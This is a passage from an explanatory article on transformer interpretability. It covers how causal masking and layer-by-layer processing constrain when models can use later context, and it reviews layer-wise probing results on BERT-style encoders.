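# At what depth transformers use context, and whether computations about earlier text come in late layers

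## What can each layer of a transformer know about the surrounding text?

A transformer is a neural network that processes text through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, with six layers to read the source sentence and six to write the translation. Most of today's language models keep the basic design but stack more layers. GPT-2 Small has 12, Qwen2.5-32B has 64 and GPT-3 has 96. Because layer counts vary, researchers often give a layer's depth as a fraction of the total, so layer 6 of 12 and layer 32 of 64 are both at the halfway point.

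A transformer's architecture rules out some ways of using context and leaves others open, and the experiments are hard to interpret without knowing which. Many people expect context to build up gradually through the layers, so that anything depending on words further on in the text appears only in the later ones. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens.

### How a layer updates its vectors

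The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. At this stage, called layer 0, the vector reflects only which token it is and nothing about the words around it. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) makes use of this in training decoders to recover such vectors from brain recordings. Following the story the person is reading can help a decoder recover vectors from the middle layers, but it does not help with layer-0 vectors.

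Each token position has one vector that passes through every layer, and each layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but keeps whatever one layer adds available to later layers, unless one of them removes it.

A layer adds to the stream in two steps. The attention step brings in information from other positions. It computes a query from the vector at its own position, and a key and a value from the vector at each position it may read. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the matching value gets in a weighted average, and the layer adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. (Several such "heads" run side by side in each layer.) The feed-forward step, a small network, then works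 on each position separately. So attention is the only step that mixes information across positions, as DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, point out. Leaving aside some rescaling, the whole update fits on two lines:

$$a_t^{\,l} = h_t^{\,l-1} + \mathrm{Attention}^{\,l}\big(h_{S(t)}^{\,l-1}\big)$$

$$h_t^{\,l} = a_t^{\,l} + \mathrm{FeedForward}^{\,l}\big(a_t^{\,l}\big)$$

Here $h_t^{\,l}$ is the vector at position $t$ after layer $l$, and $S(t)$ is the set of positions that position $t$ can attend to. The context available to $h_t^{\,l}$ depends only on $S(t)$ and on the fact that layer $l$ takes its input from layer $l-1$.

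In a bidirectional encoder, $S(t)$ is the whole text. In a causal model it is positions 1 to $t$, because a mask gives every later position an attention weight of zero. Causal models learn by predicting the next token, which would be pointless if they could already see that token. BERT is the best-known bidirectional encoder. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) made the model's smaller version the same size as OpenAI's first GPT, a causal model. They describe the two architectures as nearly identical apart from the mask.

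The vector at position $t$ after layer $l$ therefore depends only on vectors after layer $l-1$, at all positions in an encoder and at positions up to $t$ in a causal model.

In the sentence "The bank was muddy after the flood", the word "bank" is ambiguous when it appears, and "muddy" then suggests the side of a river. The table lists the words that each vector can depend on, counting each word as one token.

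| Vector | Encoder | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| "bank" at layer 0 | "bank" | "bank" |
| "bank" after layer 1 | the whole sentence | "The bank" |
| "bank" after the last layer | the whole sentence | "The bank" |
| "muddy" after layer 1 | the whole sentence | "The bank was muddy" |
| "flood" after layer 1 | the whole sentence | the whole sentence |

At layer 1, the encoder can add information from "muddy" to the vector for "bank". That information is crude because the layer-0 vector for "muddy" only identifies the word. At layer 2, the encoder can use a vector for "muddy" that already includes information from "bank" and "flood", and later layers can build on this in the same way. The encoder might settle on the riverside sense of "bank" at layer 1 or at layer 12, and the rule doesn't make either more likely.

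In both types of model, one layer is enough to connect a position with any other position it may attend to, however far away. An exception is models that limit attention to a sliding window of the most recent $W$ positions, where reach grows with depth. DeLise and Cromelin calculate that $L$ such layers can carry information across at most $L(W-1)$ positions. They add that this describes a possible dependence and does not guarantee that any useful information is carried that far. The same caution applies to every entry in the table.

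### A causal model does not go back

In the causal column of the table, the vectors for "bank" are the same at every layer as they would be in "The bank was robbed". When the model processes "muddy", it computes new vectors at that position and leaves those at "bank" unchanged. Ordinary text generation relies on this. The keys and values of past tokens never change, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, so a program can store them once and reuse them for each new token.

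*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) studies sentences whose structure is temporarily ambiguous, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A reader first takes "the deer" as the thing hunted, then realizes at "ran" that it is the subject of a new clause. By the time a causal model reaches "ran", it has already computed its vectors for "the deer" under the mistaken analysis, and these stay in the context unchanged. Vectors from "ran" onwards can hold the corrected analysis. Both analyses are then available at later positions, and Ding notes that the architecture alone does not determine which one the model will use.

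*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) identifies a practical problem with causal models. People often compare two texts by averaging each text's token vectors and measuring how close the averages are. "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings" begin with the same three words, so a causal model gives those words identical vectors in both, and the comparison overstates how similar the sentences are. The paper's remedy is to feed in the text twice and average over only the second copy, where every token can attend to the entire first copy. The researchers tested this on sentences they built with identical openings and different endings, averaging over only the opening words of the second copy. In the causal model Mistral-7B, these averages were typically closer when the endings agreed in meaning than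 when they didn't.

The same trick helps with answering questions. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven commercial models each prompt twice, without asking for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and fell significantly in none. On multiple-choice tests, the gain was larger when the answer options came before the question. The mask should matter most in that order, since the model processes the options without having seen the question. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the extra length alone does not explain the gain. When the models did reason step by step, repetition made little difference (5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties). Leviathan and colleagues think this is because the reasoning often starts by restating the request.

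This makes it risky to compare the two types of model. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), which describes software for measuring how far a word's vector shifts with its context, warns that a lower score in a causal model need not mean that the model is less sensitive to context, since the word may have come early in its sentence.

### Results move up the stack, never down

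The other restriction is that layer $l$ attends only to vectors from layer $l-1$. Suppose a 12-layer causal model processes "The bank was muddy" and its vector at "muddy" first represents the riverside sense after layer 5. At the next word, "after", layers 6 and above can use this result. The first five layers cannot, even if the model finished processing "muddy" before "after" arrived, though they can recompute the sense from the lower-layer vectors of "bank" and "muddy". If the sense first appeared after layer 12, the last layer, no later position could read it through attention.

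Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, identified this limit early and built a variant without it, in which every layer can read a blend of all layers from earlier positions in the text. In one test, a model had to follow a walker on a small grid through 100 moves (a step forward, a left turn or a right turn) and give its final location. A standard transformer reached 68% accuracy, and the variant reached 100%. A standard transformer can try to store the walker's location and update it after each move, but each update pushes the stored location one layer higher, and the model eventually runs out of layers. It can also try to work out the whole walk at once from all the moves, but the effect of each move depends on the result of the earlier ones.

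Results from late layers can return to early layers only when the model generates text, because each token it outputs becomes the next input and enters at layer 0. Once a model has written "the river bank", every layer at every later position can use that conclusion. But Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, stress that this channel is narrow, since each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. They too tested a wider channel, feeding the model's output probabilities back in along with the token. The task was to track the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. An ordinary two-layer transformer managed up to 6 shuffles and was at chance from 12 on, even with a long training run. A two-layer model trained with the wider feedback solved every length up to the 16 shuffles used in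 training.

In an encoder, information also moves only from lower layers to higher ones, but this is less limiting because each position can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. At layer 6, the representation of "bank" can itself draw on whatever was computed at "muddy" by layer 5.

### Looking back, fetching and predicting

People use "context" for several things that happen in these models, and evidence about one of them easily passes for evidence about another.

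A *backward-looking quantity* is a fact about an earlier position that only later words can settle. The sense of "bank" in the muddy sentence and the role of "the deer" are both examples. *Enhancing the Transformer Decoder with Transition-based Syntax* (2021) gives the example of the verb "put", which means "extinguish" if "out" appears later, in which case the model may need to recompute its representation of "put". In a causal model, the settled answer can appear only at the word that settles it or at a later position.

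*Context retrieval* is the copying of information by attention from an earlier position to the current one. It does not resolve any uncertainty about the earlier text. DeLise and Cromelin gave models a prompt containing "The secret code is:" and a short code, followed by filler and a request for the code. With the full prompt available, the models almost always picked the code out of four candidates. When they discarded the code's stored vectors and kept only those of the most recent 512 positions, Mistral 7B still chose correctly 97% of the time, so vectors at later positions must have taken up information about the code while attention could still access it. Qwen2.5 0.5B chose correctly 32% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

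A *forward-looking quantity* is a prediction about tokens the model has not yet processed. After "The bank was muddy after the", a causal model divides probability among "flood", "rain", "storm" and other possible next words.

At the last position, the second "the", the model may fetch "bank" from position 2, represent the riverside sense that "muddy" settled, and prepare a guess at the next word, all in one residual stream. Backward-looking quantities in a causal model even require retrieval, since the model has to fetch "bank" at "muddy" before it can settle what kind of bank it was. The three differ in when the answer becomes available. The secret code was fully known when the model read it, the sense of "bank" could be settled only at "muddy", and the model has not yet read "flood".

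### Three ways of looking inside

To find out at which layer such quantities appear, researchers mostly rely on three tools.

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity from a model's internal vectors. *Putting words in context* (2019) states that a probe's success rate measures how much relevant information its input contains, but not whether the model uses it. For example, *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) trains a classifier to predict whether a candidate translation matches an ambiguous noun, given the noun's vector and the translation. The vectors contained a good deal of information about the noun's sense even in the first layer, and more in higher layers.

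The *logit lens* takes the step that turns a model's final vector into next-token probabilities and applies it to a vector from an intermediate layer. This shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, with examples from GPT-2. In one example, the model had to complete "autoregressive" after "aut". One early guess was "oreceptor", and the correct ending appeared in later layers. nostalgebraist cautions that the lens shows only the part of the vectors' contents that already looks like a prediction.

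*Activation patching* is an intervention in which a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an internal vector from one run into the same layer and position in the other, and then runs the remaining layers. If the output changes, it depends on the vector at that layer and position.

With all three tools, it matters whether the vector under study could have contained the information. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, apply the logit lens and patching to ambiguous words in three causal models. One of their lens sentences is "The bank of the river was muddy". The vector at "bank" cannot contain information from "river", which comes later, so any difference between it and the vector at "bank" in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money" must come from the words before "bank". One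 of their patching pairs is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The two sentences are the same up to the last word, so the vectors at "bank" are identical at every layer and swapping them would change nothing. Other items avoid this problem. In "The grizzly bear caught salmon", the disambiguating word "grizzly" comes before "bear", so the vector at "bear" can contain information from it.

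## Why expect computations that depend on later text to come in late layers?

Several familiar facts about transformers seem to lead to the late-layer expectation. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. Context accumulates with depth, so vectors in higher layers reflect more of the surrounding text.
2. To revise the reading of an earlier word, a model needs intermediate results, such as an analysis of the later words that call for the revision.
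3. Intermediate results take layers, because each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced.
4. So revisions come in late layers.

Researchers have put versions of the first three steps in print. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that a word's vectors differ more from one context to another in higher layers. The nearest statement that revision needs intermediate results comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, who describe BERT as deferring ambiguous decisions, or revising wrong ones, on the basis of higher-level information. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write that later steps of a composite computation should run in later layers, where they can receive the results of earlier steps. (They offered this as a hypothesis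 to test, and found no sign of it in Llama 3.1.)

None of these works claims that computations depending on later text come in late layers. That conclusion is an inference, and it does not fully follow. A revision that depends on an intermediate result must come after that result, but it could still come as early as layer 2 of 64.

### Does context accumulate with depth?

Ethayarajh took words that appear in many sentences, such as "dog", and measured the average cosine similarity between each word's vectors in different sentences, layer by layer. A similarity of 1 would mean that the layer ignores context. Higher layers tend to give even unrelated words similar vectors, so Ethayarajh subtracted the similarity of randomly chosen words. After this correction, similarity was lower in higher layers of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model that is not a transformer.

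This is good evidence that vectors vary more with context in higher layers, but it has little to do with later text. GPT-2 had the most context-specific vectors of the three models, and GPT-2 is causal, so its vector for "dog" can't contain information from the words after "dog". The measure doesn't track how models resolve ambiguity either. The words whose vectors varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which have no competing senses.

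Other measurements show a less steady build-up. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) examined how strongly neighboring tokens influence a token's vector. In a bidirectional model trained to fill in missing words, this influence grew until the second layer and then declined. In a causal model, information about the preceding token faded as information about the next one formed. This suggests that a model can take in much of its context early and use the remaining layers for something else.

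There is also a sense in which layers add no context at all. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, applies the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else:

$$I\big(X;\,H^{\,l+1}\big)\;\le\;I\big(X;\,H^{\,l}\big)$$

Here $H^{\,l}$ is the set of vectors at all positions after layer $l$, and $I$ measures how much information they contain about $X$. Chedid takes $X$ to be the next token, but it could also be the sense of "bank". Since layer $l+1$ computes its vectors only from those of layer $l$, it cannot add to the total information about $X$. But the information at a single position can grow, because attention brings it in from other positions. Later layers can also make information easier to extract.

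In "The bank was muddy", the layer-0 vectors together already contain all the information from the sentence that the model can use to determine which kind of bank is meant. If a probe on the vector at "bank" first identifies the right meaning in layer 6 of an encoder, the information has reached that position by then in a form the probe can read.

### Does revision need intermediate results?

Some revisions do seem to depend on a result from an earlier layer. Tenney and colleagues trained probes on every layer of BERT and tracked their outputs on individual sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first labeled "toronto" as a place. In higher layers, after they had identified "toronto" as the thing being smoked, the label changed to an organization, the sports team. This order is consistent with one result leading to the other, although probes alone cannot establish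 that. However, the sentence is a poor example of a revision that depends on later text, because "smoked" comes before "toronto" and provides at least part of the context the revision needed.

Many revisions are simpler. "Muddy" indicates a riverside regardless of the rest of the sentence, and its layer-0 vector is enough to identify the word. Tenney and colleagues found that on many of their tasks, a probe needed no more than the first 7 of BERT-large's 24 layers for most of the examples it could get right. They attributed this to shallow statistics, which are often enough for a correct guess.

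An encoder's architecture lets every layer use words on either side of a given word. The first layer can therefore use "muddy" to interpret "bank" whether it comes before, as in "the muddy bank", or after, as in "the bank was muddy". Training might still teach a model to treat earlier and later words differently, but then a delay in using later words would come from the training data or the objective.

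Distance is a slightly better reason. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the first layer of Llama 3.1 70B mainly gathers context from neighboring tokens. If so, a distant word would tend to have its effect later than a near one. Sliding windows also delay information from distant words. DeLise and Cromelin describe Meta's Muse Glimmer as repeating a pattern of three layers with a 2,048-token window and one layer with full attention. Information from a word 5,000 positions back needs three layers to arrive through intermediate positions, and the fourth layer can read that word directly. This delay is short, and it applies to plain retrieval as much as to revision.

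That leaves the number of dependent steps as the main architectural reason for a revision to take several layers.

### Counting the layers for a two-step revision

Take the text "Anna was at the bank with Tom. Ray was counting cash. Tom was fishing." A reader might first picture a financial bank, and "cash" would seem to confirm it. The last word suggests a riverbank instead, but only to a reader who takes two steps, connecting "bank" with Tom and Tom with fishing.

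Attention can select a position by its distance as well as by its content, so two layers are enough:

| Layer | Encoder | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "bank" takes in "Tom" from two positions ahead, and "fishing" takes in "Tom" from two positions back | the first "Tom" takes in "bank" from two positions back, and "fishing" takes in "Tom" from two positions back |
| 2 | the query at "bank" now contains "Tom" and matches the key at "fishing", so "bank" takes in "fishing" | the query at "fishing" now contains "Tom" and matches the key at the first "Tom", so "fishing" takes in "bank" |

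The feed-forward step of layer 2 can then combine "bank" and "fishing" into the riverside sense. The encoder has the result at "bank", while the causal model has it at "fishing", because its vectors at "bank" cannot use later words. The causal model therefore gets the result at a later position in the text, but it needs no more layers than the encoder, because it can use every layer at "fishing", starting from layer 1.

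One layer would normally not be enough. The query at "bank" in layer 1 comes from "bank" alone, so it cannot single out words connected with Tom. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves a similar limit for a similar task, in which the model must find the previous occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. A one-layer transformer can do this only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be. Greater size can help because a wide enough layer could gather the entire text into one vector, from which the feed-forward step could extract the answer.

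*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves a similar gap for searching a network of $N$ points. It measures a model's size as the number of attention heads times the vector width times the numerical precision. A one-layer model's size must grow with $N^2$, while a size of about $N \log N$ is enough for a two-layer model. In the paper's two-layer construction, the first layer only copies information from the preceding token, much as in the first row of the table.

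The examples also show that the third premise is too broad. An intermediate result requires an extra layer when it determines where the model must look next. If a revision depends on five words that the model can find independently, one layer can fetch all five, and its feed-forward step can compute what they jointly imply. We should therefore count the lookups that depend on earlier lookups, and there may be far fewer of these than steps in a grammarian's explanation.

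A revision that takes the minimum of two layers would come 17% of the way up GPT-2 Small and 3% of the way up Qwen2.5-32B, but trained models may use more than the minimum. Tenney and colleagues noticed that a given task tended to sit at the same fraction of the stack in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT. If depth depended only on the number of steps a task needs, the task would sit at the same layer number in both. So if revisions come late in large models, the cause is probably how training spreads work over the available layers.

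### What longer chains require

A revision might depend on a longer chain of lookups. Theorists have studied how the required depth grows with the length of the chain, and this growth depends heavily on the order in which the information appears.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, extend the induction task to several hops. Their example is the string "baebcabebdea". It ends in "a", and the previous "a" is followed by "b", so the one-hop answer is "b". For the second hop, the model starts from that "b", goes back to the previous "b", and takes the letter after it, "c".

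Following $k$ hops one at a time would seem to take about $k$ layers. Sanford and colleagues prove that a causal transformer can do it in

$$\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers. The trick is that all positions work in parallel. Once every position has found where its own single hop leads, it can look up where the hop from *there* leads, which gives it two hops. One more layer gives four, and the next gives eight. The researchers also trained small models on strings of 100 letters, and these came out close to the formula: four layers handled up to 4 hops, five layers up to 8, and six layers all 16 hops that they tried. Their proof that shallower models of modest size cannot keep up as $k$ grows relies on an unproven conjecture about parallel computing.

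Ma and Sojoudi find the same kind of growth in graph search. With $L \geq 3$ layers, their construction looks ahead $1+2^{L-3}$ steps, or 5 steps with five layers and 129 with ten. The number of layers needed does not always grow, even logarithmically. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) considers sequences in which the next symbol depends on the previous $k$ symbols. With attention alone, each extra layer doubles how much text a position can draw on. With layer normalization, a rescaling step that ordinary transformers include, a fixed number of layers is enough for any $k$.

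In the hopping task, each hop leads further back in the string, so a position's hops depend only on text the model has already processed, and a causal model can combine them in advance. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, study something close to the opposite case, where computations about earlier text depend on later text. Their prompt contains $L$ lookup tables in reverse order of use, followed by the starting entry and then a set of further keys for the later lookups. A causal model processes the tables before it has the keys, so it cannot compute in advance which entries of one table lead to which entries of the next.

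Chen and colleagues prove that a small causal model can do the task with $L+1$ layers, but that with only $L$ layers the model's size must grow as a power of the prompt's length. The proof relies on the causal mask and assumes no unproven conjecture. An encoder needs at most on the order of $\log L$ layers, because its table positions can attend to the keys at the end of the prompt from the first layer.

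This gives the late-layer expectation some support, but only for causal models. When the deciding information comes last and a long chain of lookups into earlier text depends on it, the model can need about one layer per lookup. The support is limited in practice because the theorem is about very long prompts. It rules out $L$-layer models whose size (heads times head dimension times precision) is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. For two layers and a million tokens, that threshold is about 1.06, far below the size of any real model. Even if each lookup took a full layer, a chain of ten would finish by layer 11, which is nearly the top of GPT-2 Small but only a sixth of the way up Qwen2.5-32B.

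A model can get by with fewer layers if it writes out its reasoning. Chen and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer can follow all $L$ lookups if it writes down one result at a time. Ma and Sojoudi's search models also backtrack from dead ends by writing each move, so they abandon a mistaken path in the text rather than between layers.

### A reason to revise early

Because layers can use only results from the layers below them, it also helps a model to revise early. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) considers a prompt in which John goes fishing and walks over to a bank, followed by the question of whether he can use an ATM there. To answer correctly, the model has to settle the sense of "bank" in a lower layer than the one where the question's tokens read from it. Otherwise, those tokens read an unresolved "bank", and the model is more likely to answer wrongly.

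In tests on Gemma 2 9B, Lepori and colleagues blocked attention to the sentence containing the clue, five layers at a time. Blocking it in roughly the first half of the layers lowered accuracy, while blocking it in later layers made no difference. The clues came before the ambiguous word, so the experiment tested ordinary use of earlier context rather than revision. But training should also favor revisions that finish before the final layers, because most revisions matter for more than one word. If a corrected role for "the deer" first appears in the last layer at "ran", it can improve only the prediction of the next word.

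### What would count for or against the expectation

Finding a revision in a high layer is not enough to support the expectation, because plain retrieval might happen in equally high layers. A fair test compares two cases that differ only in whether the deciding text comes later. For encoders, that means placing the deciding word before the ambiguous word in one case and after it in the other, while keeping the distance and the number of dependent lookups the same.

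Testing a causal model requires a different comparison, made at the deciding word and the positions after it. The garden-path sentences Ding used include suitable pairs. In "While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods", the comma settles the role of "the deer" before "ran", so the model only has to retrieve that role. Without the comma, the model has to revise the role it first gave "the deer".

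| Model and test | Would support the expectation | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder: move the deciding word from before "bank" to after it | The sense becomes readable at "bank" in a clearly higher layer when the word comes after | The layer is the same in both orders, or changes only with distance or the number of lookups |
| Encoder: block attention from "bank" to the words after it, a few layers at a time | Blocking the upper layers disturbs the reading | Only blocking the lower layers disturbs it |
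| Causal model: compare the layers at "ran" with and without the comma | Without the comma, the correct role becomes readable in a clearly higher layer, in the upper part of the stack | The layer is the same in both, or lies in the lower or middle part of the stack |
| Causal model: block attention from "ran" to the earlier words, a few layers at a time | Blocking the upper layers prevents the correction | The correction survives unless the lower or middle layers are blocked |

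Each model needs both kinds of test. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found information in earlier layers that a probe could read but that later computation bypassed. So if a probe succeeds at an early layer, that weakens the expectation only if the model also uses the information at that depth. A causal model may also form the corrected reading early at "ran" but still use the old reading from "the deer" when it processes later words. That would be evidence against a late revision, even though the model's answers might look as if it had never revised its reading.

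## What did layer-by-layer probing of bidirectional encoders find?

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers trained probes on every layer of BERT and similar encoders to find which layers make grammar and meaning readable. They found a rough order, with a word's part of speech readable in lower layers than a link between a pronoun and a distant noun. This order is weaker evidence for the late-layer expectation than it looks, because most of these studies measured the depth at which a task could be solved without recording whether the deciding words came earlier or later in the text. The few results that do separate earlier from later words conflict, and all of them come from older models with at most 24 layers.

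### A model with two separate halves

Just before BERT came out, *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) compared two LSTMs (an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time), a six-layer transformer and a 16-layer convolutional network. Each had a forward half that predicted the next word and a backward half that predicted the previous one. The two halves ran separately, and the researchers joined their vectors at each layer.

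A simple probe for parts of speech worked best on the bottom layer of the LSTM, the second layer of the transformer and the third layer of the convolutional network. A probe for constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence, worked best at the same depth or higher. To test coreference, or which noun a pronoun refers to, the researchers took 904 sentences and picked the earlier noun whose vector was most similar to the pronoun's, considering only nouns that agreed with it in number. This method worked best near the top of each model. At each model's best layer, the method found the right noun 52% to 57% of the time, compared with 47% for always choosing the first noun that agreed.

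Peters and colleagues explained the order by how much context each task needs. Identifying a phrase requires a wider stretch of text than identifying a part of speech, and the noun a pronoun refers to tends to be further away still.

Their explanation doesn't mention direction, and the models' design gives direction little chance to matter. The backward half processes later words just as the forward half processes earlier ones, so there is no obvious reason for later words to have their effect in a higher layer. The order of tasks appeared anyway, so finding the same order in BERT is not by itself evidence that BERT uses later words in later layers.

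### Two ways to give a task a depth

Every layer of BERT can use the text both before and after each token. In 2019, Tenney and colleagues studied BERT on eight tasks using edge probing, in which a probe receives the vectors for one or two spans of text and predicts a label. To label a semantic role in "The lawyer questioned the judge", for example, the probe would get the vectors for "questioned" and "the judge", and the correct label would identify the judge as the one being questioned. The probe doesn't see the rest of the sentence, so any information it needs from there must already be in those vectors. BERT's weights stayed fixed, so training the probe couldn't change what the layers encoded.

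The probe works on a weighted average of the layers:

$$\mathbf{h}_{i} = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)}\,\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $\gamma$ is an overall scale, and the weights $s^{(\ell)}$ are positive and add up to 1. The probe learns these weights separately for each task. Their *center of gravity* is the average layer the probe draws on:

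$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s^{(\ell)}$$

The other measure comes from training a series of probes. The first may use only layer 0, the next may use layers 0 and 1, and so on up the stack. The gain from a layer is the improvement in score when the probe may use that layer too:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$$

Averaging the layer numbers, with the gains as weights, gives the *expected layer*:

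$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

This is roughly the layer at which the probe first solves a typical example, excluding examples it solves at layer 0 or never solves.

An invented encoder with four layers shows how far apart the two numbers can be:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $s^{(\ell)}$ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
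| Score using layers up to this one | 60 | 80 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Gain $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ | | 20 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The center of gravity is 0.10 + 0.40 + 1.20 + 1.00 = 2.7. The expected layer is (20 + 12 + 9 + 4) / 30 = 1.5. Both correctly describe the same encoder. Most examples that need context become solvable at layer 1, but a few hard ones need layer 3. If the vectors at layer 3 also keep most of what the probe could use at layer 1, a probe with a single set of weights for all examples does best by giving layer 3 the most weight.

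### The order in BERT-large

Both measures placed parts of speech lowest in the 24-layer BERT-large, followed by constituents, dependencies (the grammatical links between words), semantic roles, and coreference. The paper's title refers to this order because older language software ran such steps one after another in a pipeline.

Some tasks were not clearly tied to particular layers. Probes could already identify many named entities, such as people and organizations, after layer 1, but others needed many more layers. For classifying the relation between two phrases, the weights were nearly even across all layers, and the scores kept improving through almost all of them. Tenney and colleagues concluded that grammatical information is concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning is generally spread out.

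The two measures also gave different depths, much as in the invented example. The largest gains on many tasks came in the first 7 layers, but the probes put most of their weight on layers 9 to 20, between 38% and 83% of the way up. The heaviest weights tended to fall on the last layers that still improved the score, or just after them. The same experiment can therefore support the claim that BERT does a task early or late, depending on whether one asks about most examples or about the layers that are most useful to a probe overall.

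We can learn little from either number about words whose reading depends on context, because both numbers are averages over all words and these words are a minority. When Tenney and colleagues examined individual sentences, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, without any context. Most of the words whose tags depend on context are in the other 11%.

### How well the order held up

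De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the experiment in Dutch, with a Dutch BERT and the multilingual version of BERT. They found roughly the same order of tasks in both. The weights peaked between layers 5 and 9 of 12 and then fell, and the peak always came earlier in the multilingual model. They suggest that the weights may fall because the model has to output specific words at the end, so the last layers lose some general information about grammar.

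They then looked more closely at parts of speech, using a separate probe for each layer of each model. All 26 probes were correct on 85% of the words. On the other 1,720 words, the effect of depth varied by part of speech. Scores for function words, such as conjunctions and pronouns, rose for about six layers and then mostly held steady. Scores for verbs kept improving for longer than scores for nouns. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to tell apart in the upper layers.

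Some words changed label more than once. In a sentence about people who are "free but responsible", the multilingual model's probes labeled *maar* ("but") correctly in the lowest layers, incorrectly as an adverb in layers 3 to 7, and then correctly again. Such a word has no single layer at which its label is settled. De Vries and colleagues concluded that the pipeline is less neat than the peaks suggest, because useful information for each task is spread over many layers.

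A stronger objection came from Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* They argued that the layer where a probe scores highest is the wrong place to look, because a layer can score well merely by passing on what lower layers worked out. In a real pipeline, one would locate a step where it adds its information. They therefore measured how much better a probe does with two neighboring layers than with only the lower one:

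$$\mathrm{Gain}_\ell = \mathrm{Acc}\big([h^{\ell};\,h^{\ell-1}]\big) - \mathrm{Acc}\big(h^{\ell-1}\big)$$

The measure sets negative gains to zero and divides each layer's gain by the total. If the gains in the invented encoder above came from this measure, layer 1 would account for 20 of 30 points, or 67%.

Kunz and Kuhlmann chose pairs of tasks with a clear expected order. One pair compared words used as their most common part of speech with words used as a less common one, like "can" in "a can of soup". The less common uses should be identified in later layers because the model needs context to override the default. The other pair compared finding a word's grammatical head (its "parent") with finding the head of that head (its "grandparent"). The table gives averages over seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language.

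| Task | Layer with the highest accuracy | Layer with the largest gain | Share of total gain in layers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common tag | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Less common tag | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

Accuracy peaks in the expected order for both pairs, but the largest gains do not follow that order. For less common tags, the largest gain usually comes in the first layer, as soon as the model can use any context. For parents and grandparents, the expected order appears only in the last column, where the early layers account for a somewhat smaller share of the harder task.

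Choosing a less common tag is a small case of context overriding a default reading, so this result bears on the late-layer expectation. If overriding a default generally took a long chain of steps, we wouldn't expect the first layers to contribute three quarters of the gain. However, parts of speech are easy, and these figures don't show whether the helpful context came before or after the word. The measure also assumes that information builds up across layers. The residual stream can carry information past a layer, but Kunz and Kuhlmann note that their results would mean less if information faded and returned.

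The models also varied widely around these averages. For less common tags, the first layer supplied 55% of the gain in the Finnish model and 3% in the Turkish one. For parents, the first three layers supplied 79% of the gain in the Czech model and 27% in the Hebrew one. The models differed in language, training data and other details, so the cause of the variation is unclear. Because models vary this much, a result from English BERT alone is weak evidence about encoders in general.

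For word meaning, *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) also found that context had the strongest effects in BERT's lower layers and that the top two layers added little. BERT effectively used about five words on either side. Together, these studies support an average order of tasks, but not the idea that most contextual interpretation happens in the upper layers.

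### Sentences in which a label changes

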